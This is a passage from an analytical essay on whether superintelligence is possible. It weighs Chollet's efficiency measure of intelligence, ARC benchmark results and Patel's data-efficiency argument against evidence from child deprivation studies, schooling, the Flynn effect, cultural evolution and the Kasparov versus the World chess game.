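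- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing for someone who has both the learner's starting state and the simplest program that handles every practice example perfectly. If the test is just like the practice, nothing is missing and the difficulty is zero.

Chollet combines them as follows:

$$I = \underset{T \,\in\, \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

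Here $T$ is a task, $\omega_T$ is its value and $\theta_T$ is the skill level it requires. $C$ is a course of practice that brings the learner to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. In the fraction, $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, $P_T$ is prior knowledge and $E$ is experience. A learner that reaches the required level only half the time loses about half the credit.

In a toy comparison, two learners both reach the required skill at the 1,000-bit task. Each starts with 200 bits, gets another 500 from practice examples, and has to generalise to get the last 300. The fast learner needs to see each example only once. The slow learner has to see each one five times, so the same 500 bits are counted as new five times. A third system has the whole solution built in.

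| | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner needs five times as much practice and scores about a quarter as high. The gap in scores is less than fivefold because the priors, which are the same for both, also count toward the score. The third system scores zero, although it does the task as well as the others.

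That zero matters for the argument about superintelligence because Bostrom's definition concerns what a system can do, while Chollet says explicitly that comparing the highest skill two systems reach doesn't compare their intelligence. A system could outperform every human at nearly everything and still score low on Chollet's measure if it needed enormous amounts of data to reach that level. His measure is most relevant to problems that nobody foresaw, since developers can't build in the answers or collect examples in advance.

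The formula also leaves out time. Two learners that need the same examples get the same score even if one takes a year to learn from them and the other takes a second. Chollet lists efficiency in time, computation, energy and risk as possible additions.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore built a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has three attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as basic counting and geometry, the persistence of objects, and the fact that agents have goals. He kept 200 puzzles private so developers could not prepare for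 them.

### Chollet's bound

In his 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that there is "no *a priori* reason" to assume that human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound, and that a system with greater efficiency or a broader scope would be more intelligent than humans. This view already differed from the conclusion of his 2017 essay.

By the spring of 2026, Chollet was emphasizing that intelligence has an upper limit. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet rejects talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, since improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell takes him to mean that human intelligence is already close to the bound. Chollet also expects machines to have advantages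 in speed, working memory and recall, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

Chollet does not appear to think that today's AI is near the bound. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had plateaued on true generalisation. According to an automated summary of a March 2026 Y Combinator interview, he predicts artificial general intelligence by about 2030, and his new laboratory aims to develop a learning method that is much closer to optimal than deep learning and keeps improving without human involvement. If the summary is accurate, he is now trying to build something like the self-improving system he called implausible in 2017, though he still disputes how much it would gain by surpassing humans.

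His reason for expecting a limit has changed too. In 2017 he argued that the environment was the bottleneck, so a better brain could do nothing more with it. His later argument is that learning itself is limited, because no learner can get more out of a set of examples than the examples contain. Nobody can work out a coin's bias to three decimal places from four flips, for example. This limit surely exists, at least once we have fixed the tasks and the starting assumptions.

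Even if intelligence has a limit, humans may not be near it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 1 per cent of its coal's heat into work, though the laws of thermodynamics allowed roughly 20 per cent at those temperatures. To work out how close humans are to the limit, we would need to know the best possible performance on a range of tasks and how well humans do on the same tasks.

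Chollet's 2019 paper has some evidence of this kind. When people try to find the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat map, they quickly come close to the best answer. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. People are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much weaker in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. These are tests of search more than of learning from examples, so they don't measure the conversion ratio directly. But they suggest that human intelligence is close to the best possible on some problems and far from it on others, and Chollet used them to show how specialised it is.

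Towell, although a critic, grants that humans are close to the bound for learning from few examples, citing ARC, on which people score about 85 per cent and AI systems score significantly lower. This comparison does not show how far either is from the best possible learner. It is also out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original version in July 2026.

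Even if humans are near the limit of how efficiently a mind can learn from information, that doesn't limit how much a mind can learn in total. A modern gas-fired power station is fairly close to the highest efficiency that physics allows, but ten of them still produce ten times as much electricity as one. A machine that learned no more from each medical paper than a good doctor does could still learn more in total by reading all of them.

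### Whether tools make up the difference

Chollet answers that people can, in effect, read all of them too, with databases and computers. Towell calls this the weakest point in Chollet's argument. He says a notebook lets someone store 500 variables, but that person still has to reason about them roughly seven at a time. They would therefore miss a pattern that involves all 500 and doesn't show up in any seven.

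A simple case shows that this is partly right. Imagine 500 lights that go on and off at random, except that the number of lights on is always even. Any seven of them, or even any 499, look completely random. But someone with a pencil can count the lit ones one at a time and will get an even number every time. So a person who can take in only a few lights at once can still find the pattern, if they think to count.

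If the rule applies only to some unknown selection of the lights, there are about $2^{500}$ possible selections. Algebra reduces the problem to a set of simultaneous equations that can be solved in about 40 million small steps. A person doing one step a second without sleep would need more than a year, while a computer needs a fraction of a second. So a human with a computer does find the pattern, as Chollet would say, but only because a human once invented the method and the computer does everything else.

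Towell's main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Scientists had worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers without solving it. Towell attributes their failure to the thousands of interactions in a protein, which no one can hold in mind at once. His explanation is plausible, though he offers no measurement to support it. AlphaFold learned from a very large collection of structures that scientists had already determined, so it is evidence that a system can go far beyond human skill without learning efficiently.

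Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is one of the external tools. That is fair for AlphaFold, because people chose the problem and use the answers. The reply gets weaker as the tool takes over more of the work. If a machine chooses the questions, designs the methods and checks the results, the person using it benefits from its abilities but does not have them. Towell's first objection is that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees weakness wherever evolution did not test us. This is too strong, for the same reason that Chollet's own use of the theorem was.

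### How much data people and models need

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known recent comparison of human and machine learning in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. Companies train the leading AI models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is near the top of the range his figures give. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times.

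Patel makes similar comparisons for physical skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if we include the previous 16 years of moving about in the world, he estimates that the total is at most a thousandth of the data Waymo and Tesla have needed for their cars.

One objection is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that the senses might bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. But he points out that people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this input and have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even fewer words than his estimate. This is a good reason to think that the volume of sensory data isn't what makes people intelligent, although everyone in these examples still has some senses.

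The other main objection is that evolution did our pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, only 1 or 2 per cent of which codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model (the numbers that training adjusts) take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller, about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters carries only two bits. It can't contain anything like a trained network. Patel thinks that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

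Chollet counts innate knowledge about the world as priors, which lower the intelligence score, but he regards innate strategies for learning as part of intelligence itself. If Patel is right about the genome, most of what we inherited counts as intelligence. The size of the genome can't settle this, though, because Chollet measures priors against the shortest program for a task, and for all anyone knows, the useful core of that program would fit into a gigabyte many times over.

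Larger models learn more from the same data, so one might hope to close the gap by making them bigger. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. He tests the idea with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 study of a language model called Chinchilla:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When developers split a fixed computing budget optimally between model size and data, the $N$ term is about 0.82 times as large as the $D$ term. An infinitely large model would remove the $N$ term. The $D$ term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 with no change in the error, so $D$ could shrink by a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes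 that humans are on a different curve, because even infinite size would leave most of the gap. The formula describes one way of training, and DeepMind fitted it to models far smaller than today's, so it is weak evidence about what another method of learning could achieve.

Patel's headline ratio also mixes learning efficiency with breadth, because the models learn far more than any person does. Someone who grows up on 200 million words might know two languages and one trade, while a leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on law, chemistry and medieval history. Models need some of the extra data to acquire that breadth. Chollet's measure would count only the information relevant to each task, but nobody has worked out that figure for a person or a model.

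The stronger part of Patel's case is therefore about how much training each additional skill takes. An educated adult can learn a new programming language with far fewer than a hundred teachers, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, then have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

A trained model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. This is closer than training is to what an educated adult does when facing something new. The third version of ARC tests a related ability. It puts systems into small games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on it in September 2026, depending on the software around the model, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. So a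 system that learned very inefficiently in training may still learn efficiently afterwards, at least in games of this kind.

If current models learn so much less efficiently than humans, humans can't be the worst possible learners, but the gap doesn't show that humans are near the best. The models could equally be poor learners with a lot of room to improve. They can still be useful despite this inefficiency. Patel notes that a company pays for training once and then uses the result in billions of sessions, so training can be "ludicrously inefficient" and still profitable. He expects the inefficiency to matter most in jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data.

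### Ranking minds on a single line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that there is a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, but see no neutral way to weight the possible goals and environments. They argue that if one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally reasonable formula will give it a very different number.

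They call human-like thinking "familiar" intelligence and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities next to failures that few people would show. Their best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who took the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People have comparable weak spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from those that humans lack general intelligence.

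The same reasoning applies to high scores. Language models already do better than the average person on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go with a wider set of abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect the same link in a different kind of system. So neither one silly mistake nor one high test score is enough to judge a model's overall intelligence.

This is a strong argument against calling an AI "twice as intelligent" as a person, but a much weaker one against the possibility of superintelligence, which doesn't require a single scale. Suppose a person scores 5, 5 and 5 on three tasks and a machine scores 20, 7 and 6. The machine's profile is very uneven, but its overall score is higher however we weight the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI. A difference in design makes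 a different profile likely, but the machine could still outscore people on every task.

Yudkowsky's side does not defend the idea that intelligence is a single quantity either. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It also grants that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and maintains only that there are levels AI has not yet reached.

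A rough ordering may be enough for that. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by comparing intelligence to physical strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, because he would win at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because one might box better and the other lift more. The word "strength" is useful because different kinds of strength tend to go together. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands, and 0.72 between verbal and math scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. He adds that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both parts of the SAT.

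Alexander then argues that an intelligence explosion needs nothing more than this. In his analogy, steroids are in a box with a tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger, whatever strength ultimately is. He claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

His examples are convincing for large differences within one family of things. He goes further and suggests that people, animals and artefacts that are better at the mathematical part are generally better at the verbal part too. A pocket calculator is an exception, since it is better than anyone at arithmetic but can't read. Chollet makes the opposite point with a similar comparison to the body. If we tested many people at running, swimming and throwing, the results would correlate and we would find a general factor of physical fitness, but even the fittest person would be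 helpless on Venus.

### Why a g factor in people need not describe machines

The g factor comes from correlations across a group of people, so it depends on who is in the group. If four AI models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a coding test, and each gets the same score on a test of medical knowledge, the two tests correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the variation in scores. If two specialised models are added, one scoring 90 in coding and 10 in medicine and the other the reverse, the correlation falls to about −0.23 and the general factor disappears, even though the first four models' scores have not changed.

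The causes may differ as well. Among people, the correlation could come partly from health, schooling and genes that affect the whole brain. Among language models, an obvious possible cause is the scale of training, since a company that spends more on computing and data usually improves its model at many things at once. A general factor in the models' scores might therefore mostly reflect how much companies spent on training. That factor would be real and useful for prediction, but it would not show that the models contain the same thing that varies among people.

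In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) doubt that such a factor is much use for judging language models. They compared models' scores on two versions of ARC with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and with their performance on practical tasks such as extracting names from a text. A model that did better on ARC often did no better on the other measures. They conclude that evaluators should stop looking for a hidden quantity called intelligence. Evaluators should instead measure generality, which the paper defines as average performance over a range of tasks, and how steadily success declines as tasks get harder. The average alone is not enough, because a model that fails the easy half of the tasks can have the same average as one that fails the hard half.

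Their charts are not a factor analysis, and LMArena partly measures which style of answer people like. The weak match is also compatible with Alexander's view. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but it predicts little about who scores most in a professional league, because nearly everyone there is tall. Likewise, the leading models may be so close in ability that which one does better varies from task to task, even though all of them are far ahead of GPT-2 at everything.

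A better experiment would measure how well scores on familiar tests predict scores on a new, unrelated test, using models of similar size from different developers, including some that learn by different methods. If the predictions were accurate, something like a machine g would exist. Like IQ, though, it would only compare the members of one group with each other.

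## What upbringing, culture and other species show

Chollet's second premise is that a brain becomes intelligent only through a body, an upbringing and a culture. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have tested parts of this on people, and some of their studies are much stronger than others. The strongest randomly assigned children to different surroundings.

### Abandoned children in Bucharest

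Children who spend their early years in orphanages do badly on IQ tests. According to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, children who are adopted later tend to have lower IQs. But adoptive parents may choose the healthiest children, and that alone could produce the pattern.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project got round this problem by assigning children to foster care at random. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson et al., 2007) describes how the researchers began with 187 children under 31 months old in six Romanian institutions and excluded 51 for medical reasons. They then drew numbers from a hat to decide which half of the other 136 would go to foster families and which half would stay in the institutions. The fostered children were 21 months old on average when they were placed. The project had to recruit the foster families itself because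 the city had almost no foster care.

*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the remaining members of this sample at age 18, nearly 14 years after the project handed the foster homes over to the local authorities.

| Group | Average IQ at 4½ | Average IQ at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in an institution | 73 | 65 |
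| Assigned to foster care | 81 | 73 |
| Never in an institution | 109 | 95 |

The two columns come from different tests, so the lower scores at 18 don't mean the children declined. Humphreys and colleagues estimate that foster care raised scores at 18 by nine points. Only 95 people were left in the two groups, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 1 to 17 points.

Nine points is probably less than the full difference between growing up in a family and growing up in an institution. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* explains that the researchers did not interfere with later placements, so many children in the institutional group also moved to families as places became available. The gap of more than 20 points between the foster children and those who had never been in an institution is harder to interpret, because that comparison was not randomised and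 the institutionalised children had been about half a kilogram lighter at birth.

The trial is good evidence that severe neglect lowers intelligence and that a family can undo some of the damage. But we can't conclude from it that better surroundings would raise the ability of someone who had an ordinary childhood. Correcting a shortage can help even when adding more doesn't. Too little vitamin C, for example, causes scurvy, but a person who eats fruit every day gains almost nothing from another orange. Chollet's claim that our environment is now the bottleneck is about people who weren't deprived in the first place.

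### Schooling

Studies of schooling come closer to that range, because nearly everyone in them had a family and some education. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, looked for cases where people of similar ability got different amounts of schooling. They combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, and found that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points.

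The estimate depends on the kind of comparison, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* sets out:

- Some school systems admit children by date of birth, so a child born just before the cut-off starts a year earlier than one born just after. The extra year is worth 5.2 points.
- Some governments raised the school-leaving age. An extra year at that stage is worth 2.1 points.
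- Some researchers compared people who went on to higher education with people who did not but had earlier scored the same. Here the extra year is worth 1.2 points.

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different districts, which created one of the better natural experiments. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that, among over 100,000 men who later took the army's tests, scores rose by 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

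The higher-education figure is the least secure. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110 on a test, but over many tests one would average 113 and the other 107. If the more able one is more likely to go to university, she will probably do better on a later test even if university did nothing for her. Controlling for the first score doesn't remove this error, and the estimated effect of university shrinks once researchers allow for it.

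It is also unclear what school improves. Stuart Ritchie and two colleagues studied about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten more at 70. Those with more education had improved on particular skills, but the researchers found no sign that education had raised the g factor. So schooling may work more by giving people useful mental tools than by raising their general ability, which is roughly how Chollet thinks of culture.

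### A century of rising scores

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, according to two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. At that rate, scores rise 30 points in a century, so an average person in 1900 would score about 70 by the standards of 2000, lower than roughly 98 per cent of people. Nobody thinks our great-grandparents were that limited, which is why *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cautions that younger generations do better on the tests without necessarily being "smarter" in practice.

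In several countries the scores have since started to fall. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bratsberg and Rogeberg looked for the reason in the records of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. They date the decline from men born after 1975, and summarised the work in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019). They found both the rise and the fall when they compared brothers with the same two parents. If less able families had been having more children, the national average would have dropped, but younger brothers would not have scored lower than older ones. So something in their environment changed, though Bratsberg and Rogeberg do not claim to know what.

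The scores may have fallen because the tests are out of date. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions outdated vocabulary questions and young men's habit of using their devices for arithmetic. If that explanation is right, we can infer little from the fall about how well they solve problems when they have a phone.

Both trends support the idea that surroundings quickly affect test performance, but fit less well with the idea that surroundings are the bottleneck. Norwegians born in 1991 scored lower than those born in 1975, even though they grew up with far more information within reach. Richer surroundings evidently don't raise this kind of ability by themselves.

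### Feral and isolated children

Chollet relied on the example of feral children and did not cite any of these studies. In the passage MIRI quotes, he says such children "become effectively animals" and can never afterwards learn language or human behaviour.

The best-known case is Victor, a boy of about 12 whom villagers caught in southern France around 1800. The physician Jean Itard taught him for five years, and Victor learned to recognise some written words but hardly spoke. Nobody knows what he was like before he lived in the woods. Philippe Pinel, the leading psychiatrist in Paris, thought he had been disabled from birth, and parents may have been more likely to abandon such a child. The Bucharest study dealt with this problem by assigning children to foster care at random, but Victor's case has no such comparison. The story of Kamala and Amala, two Indian girls whom wolves had supposedly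 raised, depends on the account of the missionary who ran their orphanage, and the French surgeon Serge Aroles concluded from archives that the missionary had made it up.

Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her in a room until she was 13, is much better documented. She learned many words but never ordinary grammar. Her father had also beaten and underfed her, and had believed from early on that she was disabled, so even in her case isolation is only one possible cause.

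Other cases contradict the claim that such children cannot recover. In 1947 the sociologist Kingsley Davis described a girl, Isabelle, who had spent her first six and a half years shut away with a mother who could neither hear nor speak. Within about two years of intensive teaching, she had caught up with other children her age. The Czech psychologist Jarmila Koluchová followed twin boys whose stepmother had kept them isolated from about 18 months old until they were seven. They could barely speak when the authorities found them, but by 14 their IQs were average. Isabelle had her mother and the twins had each other, which may explain why they recovered. These cases suggest that early company and language matter, but there are too few children, with too many differences between them, to show how much.

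### The collective brain

A gifted person 10,000 years ago had the care that the children in Bucharest lacked, but none of the knowledge people have gained since. This dependence on accumulated knowledge is the part of Chollet's premise with the largest consequences. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), the anthropologists Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that most innovation comes from people copying one another, making lucky mistakes, and combining ideas from different sources. They think its speed depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy, and how much they differ in what they try.

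*The Secret of Our Success*, by Henrich, describes how Tukanoan women in Colombia prepare bitter cassava, a root that feeds many people in the Amazon but contains substances that release cyanide. The women scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but would leave enough poison to damage the nerves over several years. A clever newcomer would see no reason for most of the work, and experimenting would help little because the harm takes so long to appear. The women don't need to understand the chemistry, because they learned the method from their mothers.

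Henrich had put part of the theory into a formula in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but by different amounts, and now and then a pupil overtakes the master. Given a convenient assumption about how the results vary, the average skill changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $N$ is the number of people who learn from each other, $\alpha$ is how far the most common result falls below the master's, and $\beta$ is how widely the results spread. If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, a skill survives in any population above about 620. If it is nine times $\beta$, the skill needs about 4,550 people, and a smaller group slowly forgets it. Two populations with identical brains can therefore move in opposite directions.

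Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the prediction in 2013 with a computer game. They showed every player how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The players then worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could watch how others in their group made the objects. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

Other experiments complicate this. In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found that people who built paper planes did no better with more models to learn from, perhaps because a paper plane is so simple that one model is enough. In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd found that groups whose members could see everyone's work did worse on one task than groups with partial contact, because their members all settled on the same approach too early. A game among 16 students is also very different from a society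 of thousands.

For evidence at that scale, Henrich turned to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its population was probably about 4,000. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only a couple of dozen kinds of tools, while people on the mainland had hundreds. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but that both practices had died out. Henrich argues that the island had too few people to maintain difficult skills.

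Critics reply that Tasmanians may have had better uses for their time. Dwight Read argued that their tools suited the food available to them, and others have suggested that seals and shellfish provided more food for the effort than fish did. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues questioned whether population size explains the complexity of prehistoric technology anywhere. Among recorded hunter-gatherers, the risks of the local environment often predict technological complexity better than population size does. Tasmania is one island, and nobody can measure $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for skills that vanished thousands of years ago, so I put more weight on the experiments.

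Individual brains still matter. Muthukrishna and Henrich point to discoveries that two people made independently, such as natural selection, as a sign that the ideas behind them were already circulating. But thousands of other naturalists were exposed to the same ideas as Darwin and Wallace and didn't discover natural selection.

### Children, apes and neurons

Comparisons with other species can show which abilities humans bring to this process. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, telling which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of these right, and orangutans 59 per cent. The other tests were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's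 gaze. The children got 74 per cent of these right, and both kinds of ape about 35 per cent.

So before children can read or go to school, their clearest advantage is in learning from other people, as we would expect from the collective-brain account. The comparison was not quite even, because only the children were tested by a member of their own species. They were also tested at an age when the human brain still has years of development ahead. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems too, and these results can't show whether that is because of their culture or their brains.

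Human brains are bigger than chimpanzees' and have about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many. About 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, against 6 or 7 billion in a chimpanzee. But an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, and the long-finned pilot whale has some 37 billion in its cortex, more than twice the human number. Neither species has developed advanced technology, so neuron count alone doesn't rank species by intelligence. And because humans have both more neurons and more to learn than apes do, comparing their neuron counts can't separate the two effects.

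Yudkowsky goes further, inferring from the growth of our ancestors' brains that improvements in the brain's "software" made extra tissue more useful. A human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which other organs could use instead. Suppose a mutation allows a brain to do the same work with fewer neurons. If more thinking brought little advantage, or more neurons brought little more thinking, brains would shrink, because individuals with smaller brains would do better by having energy to spare for, say, fighting off disease. In fact, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by Yudkowsky's figure (most estimates are between three and four). Similarly, cheaper lighting can lead people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

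He also argues that the differences between us and *Australopithecus* did not require a brain a hundred times larger. This counts against theories on which every modest gain in intelligence requires a huge increase in hardware.

Yudkowsky himself points out several weaknesses. The birth canal may have limited brain size, so a fourfold increase is weak evidence of what a larger one would have brought. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, which suggests that selection for size has not been strong in recent times. And natural selection favors having more surviving offspring, which is only loosely connected with thinking; John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme intelligence, had one child.

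Brains may have grown for other reasons. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) describes the hypothesis that a richer diet let our ancestors manage with a smaller gut, which freed energy for the brain. Brains could then have grown even if each extra neuron was no more useful than before. Klotz also mentions the Irish elk, whose enormous antlers helped males compete with each other. Similarly, if intelligence mainly helped people outwit their neighbours, it could have kept increasing their number of offspring while doing little for the group's ability to solve problems. Or brains may have grown because there was more and more culture to learn, as Muthukrishna and Henrich think. Yudkowsky's rising returns would then be real, but they would depend on being surrounded by people worth copying.

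This last possibility leads to an argument that Yudkowsky states at length against his own position. Perhaps humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees because they crossed a threshold at which knowledge began to accumulate. A species can cross it only once. The step from passing on nothing to passing on 1 per cent of what one knows may matter more than the step from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. If so, we should not expect a second jump of the same size from an AI with a better brain than ours.

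He answers that humans may be barely over the threshold. People already had speech and writing when printing arrived, yet printing still seems to have brought very large gains. He finds it hard to believe that so young a species has already passed every important threshold, but he concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute such a theory. The printing example is the best part of his answer, and it fits Henrich's formula because a printed manual reduces what gets lost in copying.

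### What a machine can take from culture

If the situational claim is right about people, a human brain needs care, schooling and thousands of years of other people's discoveries. It then matters how long a machine would take to acquire the equivalent.

Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, compares upbringing with eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly in a child who sees no light, but this doesn't mean that light contains all the information a brain needs to see. Practically every child in our evolutionary past saw light, so genes that relied on it could spread, even if other genes could have developed vision in the dark. Children have also always grown up among people, and their brains may depend on company in the same way. We can't infer from this how much of intelligence comes from outside, or that a designed mind would need the same upbringing. Engineers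 can use solutions that no animal evolved, such as wheels on cars.

One result from Bucharest fits this reading. Humphreys and colleagues found that most of foster care's effect on IQ was accounted for by how securely a child was attached to its caregiver at three and a half. This finding is only suggestive, because attachment was not randomly assigned and better food or schools may also have helped. But if human children need a secure bond with an adult, we can infer little from that about what a machine needs.

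Yudkowsky also objects that Chollet's reasoning doesn't show that learning must take long, even though any learner needs some experience to get from general expectations to a particular skill. He asks why it should matter if an AI needs three days to learn to control an octopus's body. He adds that human culture had no teacher either, since we "didn't learn from aliens".

This objection works, but it shows only that slow learning is unproven. Language models have since provided some direct evidence. Developers train them in months on a large part of what people have written, far faster than any child could absorb it. Unlike Chollet's gifted person of 10,000 years ago, such a model starts with chemistry textbooks, and could learn from them why boiling cassava is not enough. This training also supports Chollet's point that culture is necessary, because hardly anyone thinks today's models could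 do much without the human text.

Text leaves things out, though. An article in The Conversation argued in February 2026 that human thought grows out of touch, movement and shared attention, and that models trained on text lack this grounding. It also notes that about 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A model would learn little about how Tukanoans prepare cassava if no anthropologist had written it down. The article's claim that AI systems work in isolation and do not cooperate was already out of date, because developers were by then having several copies of a model work on one task and exchange messages.

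In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of laser whose designers had published how it worked. Only the laboratories that had been in contact with someone who had already built one succeeded. The published accounts left out details that their authors didn't know were important, or didn't know they knew. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit.

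A machine that has read everything would face the same difficulty with a new laser. It could get the missing knowledge by trying things, as the first builders did, or from video and people who know how. But trying things with real equipment takes time, and faster thinking shortens only part of it. So I expect tacit knowledge to hold machines back much more in surgery, repairs and laboratory work than in mathematics or programming, where most of the necessary knowledge is written down and a computer can check the result in seconds.

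### Kasparov against the World

If human intelligence is largely collective, a machine may have to match all of humanity rather than one person. How hard that is depends on how well human minds combine.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. According to Yudkowsky, more than 50,000 people joined in at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the World's team, and a fifth strong player advised it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said that he had never put so much effort into a game. The team played far better than its best member would have alone, but it still lost to one person, even though its members had, by Yudkowsky's rough count, 10,000 times as many synapses in total.

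He blames the players' limited ability to communicate with each other. A player who understood a position could not copy that understanding into a hundred others and have each explore a different continuation. She could only post an argument and hope that people would read it, whereas programs may be able to directly share what they have learned.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky added a note saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's discussion forum, while the World could not read his thoughts. Most of the voters were also too weak to contribute much, so counting their synapses overstates the strength of his opposition. It was only one game, and the team chose its moves by majority vote, which makes poor use of a few experts among thousands of amateurs. Kasparov himself had learned from generations of earlier players, so his play also depended on culture.

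The game also tests something different from what Muthukrishna and Henrich describe. The World had to agree on each move within perhaps a day. A culture has centuries and doesn't need agreement, because people can try different things and copy whatever works.

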